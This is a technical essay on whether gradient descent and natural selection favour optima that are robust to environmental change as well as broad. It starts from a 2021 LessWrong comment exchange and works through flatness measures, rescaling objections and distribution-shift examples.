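# Whether evolution and gradient descent can select for robustness to future environmental change

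## What is the disagreement, and what do these optimisers see?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual method for training neural networks, and natural selection is the process that adapts populations to their surroundings. Both are optimisers, meaning they improve something through many small steps. What counts as an improvement depends on the conditions at the time of each step, and those conditions change. A network trained on last year's photographs has to deal with this year's, and a plant lineage adapted to wet summers goes through a dry one. Some solutions survive such a change and others fail. The question is whether optimisation itself tends to produce the ones that survive.

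Two people disagreed about this in a three-comment exchange in 2021 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), said that gradient descent and evolution both favour solutions that withstand small changes in their environment. A commenter with the username awenonian answered that neither process can do so except by favouring solutions that leave a lot of room for error under present conditions. Much of the exchange concerns what information is available to each process at a single step.

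### One step of gradient descent

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. *Deep Learning* (Higham and Higham, 2018) teaches the subject with a 23-parameter network that sorts points on a map into two categories, such as drilling sites that struck oil and sites that did not. Each training example comes with a right answer, and the loss measures how far the network's output is from that answer. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over all the examples.

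The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that gives how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a short way in the downhill direction:

new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

The learning rate, η, sets the length of the step. Computing the gradient over a large training set is slow, so stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a minibatch, a small random sample of examples. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the procedure as starting from parameters that are typically random, then repeatedly drawing a random minibatch and stepping against the gradient estimated from it.

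An example with one parameter shows the effect of choosing training examples at random. Suppose there are two training examples, and the loss on each is half the squared distance between the parameter and a target value, which is 1 for the first example and 3 for the second. When the parameter is 0, the two slopes are −1 and −3, with an average of −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on the full data moves the parameter to 0.2. A step on one random example is equally likely to move it to 0.1 or 0.3, so its average position is also 0.2. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives the general result that the expected minibatch gradient equals the gradient over the full training set, since every example has the same chance of entering the minibatch. Individual minibatch gradients can still differ from the full gradient, and Higham and Higham note that a step on a single example may not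 even reduce the overall loss.

One step of gradient descent uses the current parameters, the examples in the minibatch and the learning rate. The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current parameters but not the loss further away, so a single gradient does not show how wide the surrounding valley is.

The standard assumption, as stated in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased but Consistent Gradient Estimators* (2018), is that training examples are drawn independently from a single probability distribution. That distribution is the network's environment. Ideally, training would minimise the average loss over the whole distribution (the expected risk), but in practice it often minimises the average loss over the available examples (the empirical risk). Neither quantity includes a term for a different distribution that might later replace this one.

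### One step of natural selection

An organism's genotype is the set of genes it inherits. Mutations, which are mostly copying errors, add new variants to a population, and organisms with some variants leave more surviving offspring than others. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) describes a single generation of an animal species. The animals are born, learn throughout their lives, and die, and what they learned is lost. Differences in reproductive success slightly shift the balance of traits in the population, and selection passes on that shift.

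Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes the new frequency of a type as its old frequency times its relative fitness, which averages 1 across the population. Suppose half the birds on an island have 10 mm beaks and half have 12 mm beaks, with relative fitnesses of 0.9 and 1.1. If offspring copy their parents exactly, the next generation is 45% short-beaked and 55% long-beaked, and the average beak length has risen from 11 mm to 11.1 mm.

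The Price equation, from which Frank starts, splits any such change in an average into two parts:

change in average trait = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

The first term is the covariance between fitness *w* and the trait θ. In the beak example, it accounts for the whole 0.1 mm. The second term covers changes in the trait values themselves, such as those that mutation causes. Fitness in this equation measures how survival and reproduction actually changed the frequencies, so the advantage a beak would have in next decade's drought does not count towards its fitness this year.

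The inputs to one generation of selection are therefore the current genotypes and their frequencies, the survival and reproduction of their carriers under the conditions they met, new mutations, and a good deal of chance.

### How far the two processes are alike

The 2021 exchange treats SGD and evolution as two cases of the same kind of process, and Frank gives a formal reason for doing so. When a population narrows until all its members are close to a single value, the regression of fitness on traits becomes a gradient, and the equation for selection takes the same form as the update rule for a single set of parameters. He says this is a way to describe change mathematically, not an empirical hypothesis. The shared form allows a comparison of the two processes, but it can't show that they end up favouring the same solutions. Pope also argues that the rise of human capabilities under evolution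 is a bad analogy for AI training.

The two also gather information differently. A population tries out many genotypes at once, while SGD holds only one setting of the parameters. Frank calls SGD a "quasi-population" method because it averages gradients over several examples. Adam, a popular refinement of SGD, also combines gradients from past steps to adjust the direction and size of the next one. Plain SGD keeps no record of past gradients, so earlier minibatches influence later steps only through the current parameters, much as a population's history survives in its present genes.

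Evolution and SGD are also both local searches, which use information from a small number of neighbourhoods in the landscape. A commenter under Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) contrasted them with idealised Bayesian learning, which would have to try every point on all the data. The commenter argued that being local limits what they can find, but warned that the mathematics was not worked out. If a solution has a thousand parts that do nothing useful until all are in place, local search is no better than a random walk, and the time it needs grows exponentially with the number of parts. If the same solution can grow in chunks that each lower the loss a little, the time depends mostly on the largest chunk. So the optimum a search reaches depends on the route to it as well as on how good it is.

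### Wentworth's claim

The exchange took place in the comments on Wentworth's *The Plan* (2021), a question-and-answer post about his research priorities. His first step towards alignment was to clear up what he saw as basic confusions about agency: what it means for a bacterium, a person or a neural network to have goals or a model of the world. He thought existing theory, which described ideal agents, left out much of what real agents have in common. He wrote that most of this gap comes from the kind of optimum that real search finds.

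He described such optima as broad and robust. Broad optima are "optima whose basins fill a lot of parameter/genome space". If one pictures the loss as the height of a landscape, a broad optimum lies in a wide valley, where many nearby parameter settings do almost as well in the same environment. The biological counterpart is a genotype with many neighbours that also work. Robust means that "small changes in the distribution of the environment don't break them", even though the solution itself stays the same.

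He wrote in *The Plan* that informal arguments lead from broad and robust optima to modularity (a system built from fairly separate parts), good generalisation to new cases, compression of information, and goal-directedness. He added that good formalisations of those arguments did not exist yet and that engineering would need them. In another comment under the post, he said he expected the modularity of trained and evolved systems to come mostly from broad optima, which implies that he thought robustness contributed less to that property.

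Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) describes the wider programme. A selection theorem is a result about what kinds of agent a selection process such as evolution, machine learning or market competition will favour across a broad class of environments. It might describe optima in general, or only broad ones. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he used modularity as his main example. He said that organisms show it very consistently, that some neural networks seem to as well, and that a general principle ought to explain when and why. He also conceded that researchers lacked the right language for modularity and relied on makeshift measures.

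The disagreement over one adjective matters because, if search does not favour robustness, a theorem about robust optima may be true and still not apply to the networks and organisms that search produces.

### The three comments

awenonian accepted "broad" and balked at "robust". Gradient descent and evolution have no memory, the comment ran, so how could they register how robust an optimum is? It also offered a guess at why the idea seems plausible. Suppose a system settles on a fragile optimum and conditions then change. Nothing inside the system worked differently from a success, but observers would probably say that it had failed to optimise. If people keep the word "optimiser" for the cases that held up, successful optimisers will look as though they had been aiming at robustness all along.

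"Broadness and robustness of optima are very coupled", awenonian wrote in the first comment, and broad optima are more likely to be robust. But awenonian thought that optimisers select only for breadth. They would not favour an optimum that is robust but not broad, or prefer the more robust of two equally broad optima. awenonian offered this as a current intuition and admitted to being confused about why robustness was mentioned.

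Wentworth agreed that breadth is the only thing that matters for a process that simply optimises some function. But he replied that evolution and SGD optimise over random samples, and that it is the use of "many different random samples which I'd expect to select for robustness". He did not say what the samples are. For SGD, the obvious reading is minibatches, which each contain slightly different examples, so parameters that suit only one minibatch do badly on the next. For evolution, he may have meant that each organism encounters different weather, food and disease, or that each carries a different combination of genes, or both.

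awenonian's second comment held that this was still breadth: if an optimum is broader, samples are more likely to fall within it. The word "samples" seems to have shifted here. Wentworth's most naturally come from the environment, as training examples do, whereas samples that can fall inside an optimum are points in the space of solutions.

awenonian then argued that if someone commits to changing some aspect of the environment after a set time, evolution or SGD will run until then exactly as it would have if that person had committed to a different change. Suppose an experimenter has two identical flasks of bacteria and plans to warm one next month and chill the other. Until then, selection acts in the same way in both, chance aside, yet the choice of change affects which bacteria will turn out to be robust. Breadth, on this view, depends only on the current environment. awenonian concluded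 that the processes "cannot optimize based on your committed change before it happens", and so cannot optimise for robustness.

awenonian ended the comment by trying to reconcile the two sets of definitions, suggesting that perhaps Wentworth used "robust" for optima that work in a range of environments, and "broad" for optima that a system can hit only approximately and still get much of the benefit. But awenonian suspected that these were the same property, because "approximate strategies in fixed environments are similar to fixed strategies in approximate environments". A system moving a little to the left is like its environment moving a little to the right. No further reply from Wentworth appears below the comment.

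### What they were disagreeing about

Part of the disagreement is over whether breadth and robustness are different properties. awenonian's remark about left and right amounts to a claim that any small change in the environment has a matching small change in the solution. If that holds in general, breadth and robustness are the same property and there is little left to dispute. Whether it holds depends on definitions and geometry, so one can study the question without knowing how SGD or evolution searches.

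Wentworth replies that drawing many random samples during the search pushes an optimiser towards solutions that tolerate variation, beyond whatever it would gain from breadth alone. Theory and experiment can both address this causal claim, and the answer might differ between minibatches in gradient descent and mutations in evolution.

The scheduled change also raises the question of whether evolution or gradient descent can prepare a solution for conditions that have not yet occurred. Wentworth claimed only that small changes in the distribution leave these optima intact, while awenonian's example allows a change of any size or kind. Someone could therefore accept that a scheduled change has no influence before it arrives and still think that the variation in today's samples prepares a solution for some later conditions. How much it prepares for would depend on how closely the new conditions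 resemble the old.

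## How do broad and robust solutions differ, and when are they the same?

The loss depends on both the solution θ and the environment D, so one can write it as L(θ, D). In a neural network, θ is the list of parameters and D is the distribution of examples. In an organism, θ is the genotype, D is the habitat, and fitness replaces loss, except that higher values are better. Breadth is how little the loss rises when θ changes and D stays fixed, and robustness is how little it rises when D changes and θ stays fixed.

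Both ideas need more detail before anyone can put a number on them. For breadth, one picks a tolerance ε and asks how large the set of alternative solutions θ′ is for which

L(θ′, D) < L(θ, D) + ε

For robustness, one picks a new environment D′ and asks how much the loss rises:

L(θ, D′) − L(θ, D)

Robustness is undefined until we specify the changed environment, D′. For example, a network that recognises animals in dim photographs may fail on rotated ones. If several changes are possible, we can measure robustness by the average or the largest rise in loss across them.

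### Wentworth's reasons and Steiner's comment

Wentworth drew the same distinction in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), which *The Plan* links to. He expected broad solutions because natural selection can hardly reach a narrow peak. If every design near the peak has low fitness, no series of small improvements leads up to it. He expected robust solutions because finite samples of the environment are noisy, and he later argued much the same in his reply to awenonian.

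Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post, thought that the evolution of body plans might work in the opposite way to Wentworth's general argument. He gave the example of the HOX genes, which help to lay out the body from head to tail. Small mutations there can make big changes that are not automatically bad, such as adding an entire body segment. He called this a "reverse sort of robustness", in which a lineage can respond to a new environment with a small genetic change. He wrote that this looks, "very loosely", like low dG/dE rather than low d²F/dG², where E is environment, F is fitness and G is genome.

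The term d²F/dG² is the curvature of the fitness peak, and a peak with low curvature is broad. The term dG/dE is how far the genome moves when the environment changes. A toy fitness function separates the two:

F = −½h(G − cE)²

A narrower fitness peak can be more robust than a broad one if it moves less when the environment changes. The best genome is G = cE, where E describes the environment and c sets how far the peak moves for each unit of change in E. The peak's curvature is h. If E rises by 1 and the genome stays the same, fitness falls by ½hc². A lineage whose peak is broad but moves far (h = 1, c = 10) therefore loses 50, while one whose peak is narrower but moves only a little (h = 10, c = 1) loses 5.

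Steiner was mainly interested in evolvability, which is how easily a lineage can adapt by changing its genes. But the distance the peak moves also matters for a genotype that doesn't change, and breadth doesn't measure that distance.

### Measuring breadth by volume

The most direct measure of breadth is volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the size of the largest connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays within ε of its value at the minimum. With many parameters, small differences in width produce enormous differences in volume. A minimum that is twice as wide along each of N parameters has 2^N times the volume (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*).

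The volume is hard to estimate. The usual method measures how far one can move from the solution in a straight line before the loss crosses the threshold, repeats this in many random directions, and averages the distances raised to the power N. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, compare this to measuring a needle's volume from the inside. Nearly every random direction exits through the needle's side, so the samples rarely capture its length. They find that the usual method's estimate is very likely to be millions of orders of magnitude too small, and they improve it by sampling flat directions more often.

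The true volume can also be infinite, because a parameter that has no effect can take any value. Scherlis and Belrose avoid this by measuring breadth as the probability that a network's random initial parameters fall in the region. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate the probability of drawing a network that behaves almost identically to it at about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

### Measuring breadth by curvature

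Working with curvature takes much less computation. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives of the loss with respect to pairs of parameters. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The trace is the sum of these curvatures, the determinant is their product, and the spectral norm is the largest of them at a minimum, where none is negative.

These summaries can conflict. For example, one bowl-shaped valley with two parameters might have curvatures 1 and 1, and another might have curvatures 4 and ¼. The area of the low-loss region is proportional to 1 divided by the square root of the determinant. Both determinants are 1, so the areas are equal. But the traces are 2 and 4.25, so the second valley is sharper as measured by the trace.

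Wentworth's post used the determinant to argue that modular systems sit on broad peaks. With two parameters, the determinant is the product of their separate curvatures minus the square of an interaction term. Modularity makes the interaction term small, which makes the determinant larger and the peak narrower, not broader as he concluded. For example, if both separate curvatures are 1, an interaction term of 0.9 gives a determinant of 0.19, and the low-loss area is about 2.3 times what it would be with no interaction. When readers raised the problem, Wentworth conceded that he had plausibly made a sign error. This doesn't affect his other arguments linking modularity to broad peaks, which don't use the determinant.

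Curvature also describes only the immediate surroundings of a solution. The loss θ⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum, but the valley around it has finite width. A single flat direction makes the Hessian's determinant zero, however steep the other directions are. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) note in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that this makes the logarithm of the determinant, which some earlier work used to measure flatness, ill-defined for neural networks.

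### Measuring breadth by how volume shrinks

Lau and colleagues take their alternative from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same function. It looks at how fast the volume V(ε) of the low-loss region shrinks as the tolerance ε approaches zero. In the simplest case,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A low λ means that a lot of volume remains even at a very strict tolerance.

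For an ordinary bowl with d parameters, λ is d/2. The loss w₁² + w₂² has λ = 1, so making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter shrinks the area by a factor of 10,000. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ has λ = ¼ at its minimum, so the same change shrinks the area by a factor of only about 10. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes the coefficient as a count of the parameters that are free to vary. If 30 of 100 parameters can move without affecting the loss, and the loss is an ordinary bowl in the other 70, then λ is 35 instead of 50.

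In Bayesian learning, which spreads probability over all parameter settings, this coefficient helps determine which solutions are preferred. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the preference between two solutions with comparable training loss as roughly the difference in their coefficients times the logarithm of the number of examples. Lau and colleagues suspect that the coefficient also matters for SGD, but say that its role has been rigorously established only for the Bayesian case.

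A valley's λ does not measure its actual width. The losses ½θ² and 50θ² both have λ = ½, but the second valley is ten times narrower at any given tolerance. Scherlis and Belrose prefer to measure volume partly because they want its value at ordinary tolerances, not only the rate at which it shrinks as the tolerance approaches zero.

### Breadth depends on the environment

Each of these numbers describes a solution in a particular environment, because changing D changes the whole landscape. Fan and colleagues measured this effect using MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of the images, and all three networks had low loss on the 1% subset. When they measured basins on the landscape of a small subset, the networks trained on that subset had the largest basins and were the worst at recognising new digits.

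When the researchers computed the loss on more data, almost every basin shrank. The basins of networks trained on small datasets shrank faster than the others, so solutions that had been sharp became flat by comparison. This pattern did not hold in some cases involving a spiral-shaped classification problem and modular arithmetic, where the solution that training found had a smaller basin than solutions from larger datasets.

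If we treat the extra images as a change of environment, the solution that was broadest before the change was among the least robust to it. These measurements fit awenonian's claim that the environment alone determines how broad an optimum is. But they also mean that a ranking by breadth can reverse when the environment changes.

### Measuring robustness

Researchers often measure robustness to small changes in the input. One measure is how fast the network's output changes as the input changes, which is the gradient with respect to the input instead of the parameters. In *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020) use a related measure called feature robustness. They make limited changes to the features a network computes from each example and record the average change in loss.

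Anyone who claims that a solution withstands small changes has to state how they measure the distance between environments. Dinh and colleagues point out that preprocessing the inputs can change the size of the input gradient without changing what the system does. For example, if someone records a length in centimetres instead of metres and adjusts the network to match, the gradient per unit becomes 100 times smaller. They also cite a finding that moving an image by one to four pixels, which a person would barely notice, can greatly change the usual numerical distance between images.

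### Equally broad but not equally robust

Suppose the right answer is always y = x₁, and a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In the present environment x₂ is always 0, so setting w₁ = 1 gives zero loss for any value of w₂.

The solutions (1, 0) and (1, 3) have the same Hessian. With half the squared error as the loss, the second derivative for w₁ is the average of x₁², and every other entry is 0. The solutions also have the same low-loss region and the same local learning coefficient, ½. But if x₂ becomes 1, the model with w₂ = 0 still gives the right answer, while the one with w₂ = 3 is off by 3, so its loss is ½ × 3² = 4.5.

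Gradient descent on this loss cannot select between them. The slope of the loss with respect to w₂ is the prediction error times x₂, which is 0 on every example, so w₂ stays at its starting value.

awenonian might reply that these are two points in a single optimum, since the low-loss region runs along every value of w₂. But then one optimum, with one breadth, contains both robust and fragile solutions, and its breadth still doesn't settle how a solution will do after the change. The example counts against the idea that breadth and robustness are the same property. It supports awenonian's other claim, that an optimiser would not prefer the more robust of two equally broad solutions.

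Real data can have unused inputs too. Scherlis and Belrose tested their volume estimator on a small network trained to read handwritten digits, and found that several pixel positions are never used in the validation images. The weights attached to those pixels don't affect the network's behaviour on that set. If later images had ink in those places, the weights would start to matter, but we couldn't tell how much from the network's behaviour on the old images.

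Breadth can also fail to determine behaviour in less contrived-looking networks. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied two-layer networks and proved that flatness guarantees good performance on new examples for some combinations of architecture and data distribution. For other combinations, some of the flattest possible models did badly on new examples. Training methods that seek flat solutions failed in some of these cases but succeeded in others, so flatness alone could not explain the successes. Even where the guarantee holds, it would not automatically cover a changed distribution, which is a harder test than new examples from the same distribution.

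### Equally robust but not equally broad

A model with two parameters, f(x) = a·b·x, is enough to show the reverse case. Suppose the only training input is x = 1 and its correct output is 1. Any a and b whose product is 1 then give zero loss. The solutions (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both compute f(x) = x, so any change in the inputs or the correct outputs changes their loss by the same amount.

The loss curves more sharply around (10, 0.1) than around (1, 1). The trace of the Hessian at a solution is a² + b², which is 2 for (1, 1) and 100.01 for (10, 0.1). Increasing b by 0.1 changes the first model's output from 1 to 1.1 and the second's from 1 to 2.

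| | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Function | f(x) = x | f(x) = x |
| Hessian trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Hessian determinant | 0 | 0 |
| Loss after adding 0.1 to b | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Area of the connected low-loss region | infinite | infinite |
| Local learning coefficient | ½ | ½ |

Dinh and colleagues based their objection to flatness measures on this kind of rescaling. They studied networks of rectifiers, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into 0. Multiplying all the weights going into a layer of rectifiers by a positive number, and dividing all the weights coming out by the same number, doesn't change the network's function. They proved that, for a network with one hidden layer, this rescaling can make the largest curvature at a minimum arbitrarily large, provided the curvature there isn't zero in every direction. They also proved that every minimum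 with non-zero weights in both layers has infinite volume, so volume can't be used to rank minima unless one restricts the region being measured.

The problem gets worse if one can also choose how to write down the parameters. Weight normalisation, a common technique, stores the length of a weight vector separately from its direction. Dinh and colleagues showed that, with this technique, each minimum has equivalents that are arbitrarily sharp and others that are arbitrarily flat. They concluded that flatness means little without a specified parametrisation. They did not show that ordinary training produces such lopsided scales. They also could not find a similar problem for one measure, the steepest rise in loss within a random subset of directions.

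Several later measures are designed to remove the dependence on scale. Fan and colleagues adjust the size of each random step to the size of the weights. They also count only the region that one can reach in a straight line from the solution. In their two-parameter example, rescaling doesn't change the area of this region, because it keeps straight lines straight and stretches one axis by the same factor as it shrinks the other. If one layer has more weights than the other, the stretching and shrinking don't cancel, and the volume changes.

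Petzka and colleagues combine curvature with the size of the weights in a measure they call relative flatness. For a layer with one output, it is the squared length of the weight vector times the trace of the Hessian for those weights. For b in the example, this is b² × a², which equals 1 for both solutions. *FAM* (2023) uses this measure as a penalty during training.

The local learning coefficient also gives both solutions the same value. Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth change of parameters whose inverse is also smooth leaves it unaltered. But it still depends on how the model encodes its functions. They describe a model with one parameter w, between 0 and 1, that mixes a simple function f₁ with a random lookup table f₂:

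f = w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂

When w is near 0, changing w hardly changes w⁸, so a wide range of settings gives almost exactly the lookup table. The coefficient is 1/16 for the lookup table and ½ for the simple function. If the model used v = w⁸ as its parameter, both would have a coefficient of ½. The proof of invariance doesn't cover this replacement because the inverse of v = w⁸, the eighth root, isn't smooth at 0. The lookup table's extra breadth comes entirely from the eighth power in the formula, and this breadth would not help the table handle inputs from a new environment.

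### When a changed environment acts like a changed solution

awenonian compared a system moving a little to the left with its environment moving a little to the right. This is exactly correct when the loss depends only on the distance between the solution and a target:

L = ½h(θ − θ*)²

If θ starts at the target θ* and the target moves by δ, the loss becomes ½hδ², the same as if the target had stayed and θ had moved by δ. With δ = 0.1, the loss is 0.005 when h = 1 and 0.5 when h = 100. For a given movement of the target, the flatter valley is therefore more robust, and breadth and robustness are the same property here. Biologists look for a similar match between the effects of mutations and those of outside disturbances such as heat.

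Even here, the direction of the change matters once there are two parameters. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in the other, moving the target by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in the first direction and by 0.00005 in the second. A single number for breadth is the same for both moves, so it can't capture this difference.

In a neural network, some changes to the inputs have an exact counterpart among the parameters. A linear layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W and adds a bias b. If every input shifts by the same amount δ, the output is

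W(x + δ) + b = Wx + (b + Wδ)

which is what the original inputs would give if the bias rose by Wδ. Making every photograph brighter by the same amount therefore has the same effect as changing the first layer's biases. Petzka and colleagues use a similar identity for changes that multiply the inputs by a fixed matrix. If x becomes x + Ax for every input, the layer behaves as if W had become W + WA. A camera that makes every pixel 10% darker has the same effect as reducing all the first layer's weights by 10%. Both identities hold for the whole dataset at once.

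For one input on its own, any shift at all has a counterpart, as long as the input isn't zero:

W(x + δ) = (W + Δ)x, where Δ = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖²

Here xᵀ is x written as a row and ‖x‖ is its length. Multiplying Δ by x gives Wδ, because xᵀx equals ‖x‖² and cancels. If W = (2, 1), x = (1, 2) and δ = (0.1, 0), the shift δ raises the output by 0.2, and so does the matching weight change Δ = (0.04, 0.08).

The formula for Δ contains W, so the same shift in the input corresponds to a longer move through parameter space when the relevant weights are larger. This explains the unused-input example. Suppose x₁ = 1 and x₂ changes from 0 to 1. For the solution (1, 3), the matching change raises w₁ by 3, which takes the model far up the side of the valley. For (1, 0), the matching change is zero. The two valleys have the same width, but the new environment moves the solutions by different amounts.

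Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, turned this relationship into an inequality, which they then used in an account of what SGD favours. For a network that fits its training data exactly, with squared error as the loss,

average squared input gradient ≤ (‖W₁‖² / smallest ‖x‖²) × Hessian trace

where W₁ is the first layer's weights and ‖W₁‖ measures their size. A flat minimum therefore limits how sensitive the output is to the inputs, provided that the first layer's weights are not too big and the inputs are not too small. With x = (1, 0), the limit is 1 for the solution (1, 0) and 10 for (1, 3), and in both cases the true value equals the limit. The Hessian trace is 1 for both, so the difference comes entirely from the weights. Relative flatness also gives 1 and 10 here, because it too includes the size of the weights.

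The inequality works in only one direction, so sharpness doesn't imply sensitivity. In the rescaling example, with a as the first layer, the limit is 2 for (1, 1) and 10,001 for (10, 0.1), although the true value is 1 for both. The basic version of the result also covers only the training inputs, and Ma and Ying need further assumptions about smoothness to extend it to nearby inputs.

Equal outputs give equal losses only if the correct answer stays the same. Suppose y = x₁ and the model has w₁ = 1. If the input rises from 1 to 1.2, the correct answer also rises to 1.2, and the model gets it right. If the weight rises to 1.2 instead and the input stays at 1, the model still outputs 1.2, but the correct answer is 1 and the loss is 0.02. Petzka and colleagues therefore assume that labels are locally constant, meaning that a small change to an example's features doesn't change its correct label.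 They consider this reasonable for many image-recognition tasks, where a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat.

### Why different shifts may have no single match

A real change in the environment usually affects different examples differently. A single weight change Δ reproduces all the effects only if Δxᵢ = Wδᵢ for every example i, where xᵢ is the example's input and δᵢ is its shift. For instance, if a model has a single weight, W = 1, and the inputs are 1 and 2, reproducing a rise of 0.1 in the first input requires Δ = 0.1, while reproducing a fall of 0.1 in the second requires Δ = −0.05, so no single Δ can reproduce both.

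Adding a bias would solve this case, since two adjustable numbers can satisfy two equations. A third input with a different shift would generally make the equations impossible to satisfy again. In a linear layer, each output has one weight per input feature plus a bias, so a dataset with many more examples than features usually imposes more conditions than the layer can meet. If the same image appears twice in the new data, once brightened and once darkened, no weight change can match both, because a network with fixed weights gives one output for one image.

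A deep network also has parameters in other layers, and changing all of them together might reproduce the new outputs on every distinct training input. But this parameter change could be very large even if each shift is small. Breadth measures how far a solution's parameters can move before its loss rises, so it doesn't help much when the equivalent parameter change goes far outside the basin.

Adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network fail, are shifts of this uneven kind, because the attacker computes a separate alteration for each image. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) still found a link between flatness and robustness to them. However, it measured flatness using the loss on the attacked images, so the environment in which it measured breadth already included the change.

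## What can today's samples reveal about a change that has not happened?

awenonian's committed-change argument compares two runs with the same past and different scheduled futures. Let F be the change scheduled for time T, and let θ_T be the solution that the process has reached by then. θ_T depends on the starting point, on the environments up to T and on chance, but not on F. For the two flasks of bacteria, this means

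P(θ_T | same past, F = warming) = P(θ_T | same past, F = chilling)

The equation compares probabilities because two flasks with identical histories can end up with different genotypes by chance. It also assumes that the schedule leaves no trace before T. If the incubator's temperature drifts upwards in the week before the warming, the two histories differ and the equation need not hold. Shortening autumn days are such a trace, and a plant can respond to them before the first frost.

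Since the probabilities are equal, neither evolution nor gradient descent can tailor a solution to the particular change coming. A genotype that thrives in warmth and dies in the cold will be no more common in the flask that will be warmed than in the other flask.

awenonian drew a stronger conclusion, that these processes cannot optimise for robustness at all, and that doesn't follow. The two probabilities can be equal and high. Suppose a genotype that tolerates both warmth and cold takes over nine flasks in ten, whatever the schedule. The equation holds, and most of the flasks come through either change. A student who revises from old exam papers is in a similar position. The revision would have been the same whichever of two sealed papers was waiting, but it helps with both if they resemble the old ones.

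How much change a process can prepare for therefore depends on how the future resembles the past. The same cases may return in different proportions, or new environments may come from the same source as the old ones. There may also be no resemblance that the samples could reveal.

### Familiar cases become more or less common

A clinic may see the same illnesses all year but more influenza in winter. One can write a change like this as

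D′ = D(1 + εg)

where g is positive for cases that become more common and negative for cases that become rarer, and ε sets the size of the change. The average of g under D is zero, so the new frequencies still add up to 1, and 1 + εg can't be negative for any case. The average loss then changes by

E_D′[loss] − E_D[loss] = ε · E_D[loss × g] = ε · Cov(loss, g)

The last step works because g averages zero. The right-hand side is a property of the present environment, so anyone who specifies g can estimate the effect of the change from current samples. The formula is the first term of the Price equation, with cases in place of organisms, loss in place of the trait, and 1 + εg in place of relative fitness.

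One solution, A, may do very well on common cases and badly on rare ones, while another, B, does moderately well on both.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on common cases | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Loss on rare cases | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Average loss when rare cases are 10% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average loss when rare cases are 50% | 0.6 | 0.2 |

When the rare cases go from 10% to 50%, each becomes five times as frequent, so εg is 4 for rare cases and −4/9 for common ones. The covariance of εg with A's loss is 0.1 × 1.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 4/9 = 0.4, so A's average loss rises by 0.4, from 0.2 to 0.6. B's loss is the same on every case, so its covariance with any g is zero and no change in the frequencies can raise its average loss.

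Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, apply the same idea to changes in one part of the process that generates the data, such as how often doctors order a laboratory test for patients of a given age and state of health. They prove that the loss's initial rate of change is given by an average of covariances, which one can estimate from training data alone, and they add a second-order term for the curvature. The curvature can matter a good deal, as in their simulated clinic, where a model did slightly better when doctors ordered a few more tests but worse when they ordered many more.

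They also tried the method on a classifier that identified gender from computer-generated faces, so they could generate the changed data and check their estimates. They looked for small but damaging changes in how often attributes such as baldness and lipstick appeared on people of a given age and gender. The changes they found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average, compared with their estimate of 86.3% from unchanged data. When they allowed changes four times as large, accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on average.

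Estimates like these depend on having seen the relevant cases. If a type of case makes up one in 10,000 of the distribution, a sample of 1,000 examples has about a 90% chance of containing none. The estimates also depend on which changes researchers choose to consider. Thams and colleagues warn that if the chosen shifts leave out important real-world changes, the worst-case loss may look misleadingly low.

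### What ordinary training does with this information

Minimising the average loss gives no reason to prefer B to A, since both average 0.2. If A's loss on common cases were 0.09 instead of 0.1, its average would be 0.191 and training would favour it, although its loss after the change would still be about three times B's.

Distributionally robust optimisation does reward B. It chooses the solution whose average loss is lowest under the worst reweighting of the examples, within some limit on how far the weights may move. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, measure the size of a reweighting as half the average of (w − 1)², where w is an example's new weight relative to its old one. For a limit of r, they show that

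worst-case loss ≤ average loss + √(2r) × standard deviation of the loss

The two sides are equal if the worst reweighting gives no example a negative weight. The penalty depends on how much the losses vary across examples, so two solutions with the same average loss can rank differently.

A's losses have a standard deviation of 0.3. Raising the rare cases to 50% of the total is a reweighting of size 0.89, for which the formula gives a worst-case loss of 0.2 + 1.33 × 0.3 = 0.6. A's loss after this change is also 0.6, so no other reweighting of that size is worse for A. B's losses have a standard deviation of zero, so its worst-case loss stays at 0.2.

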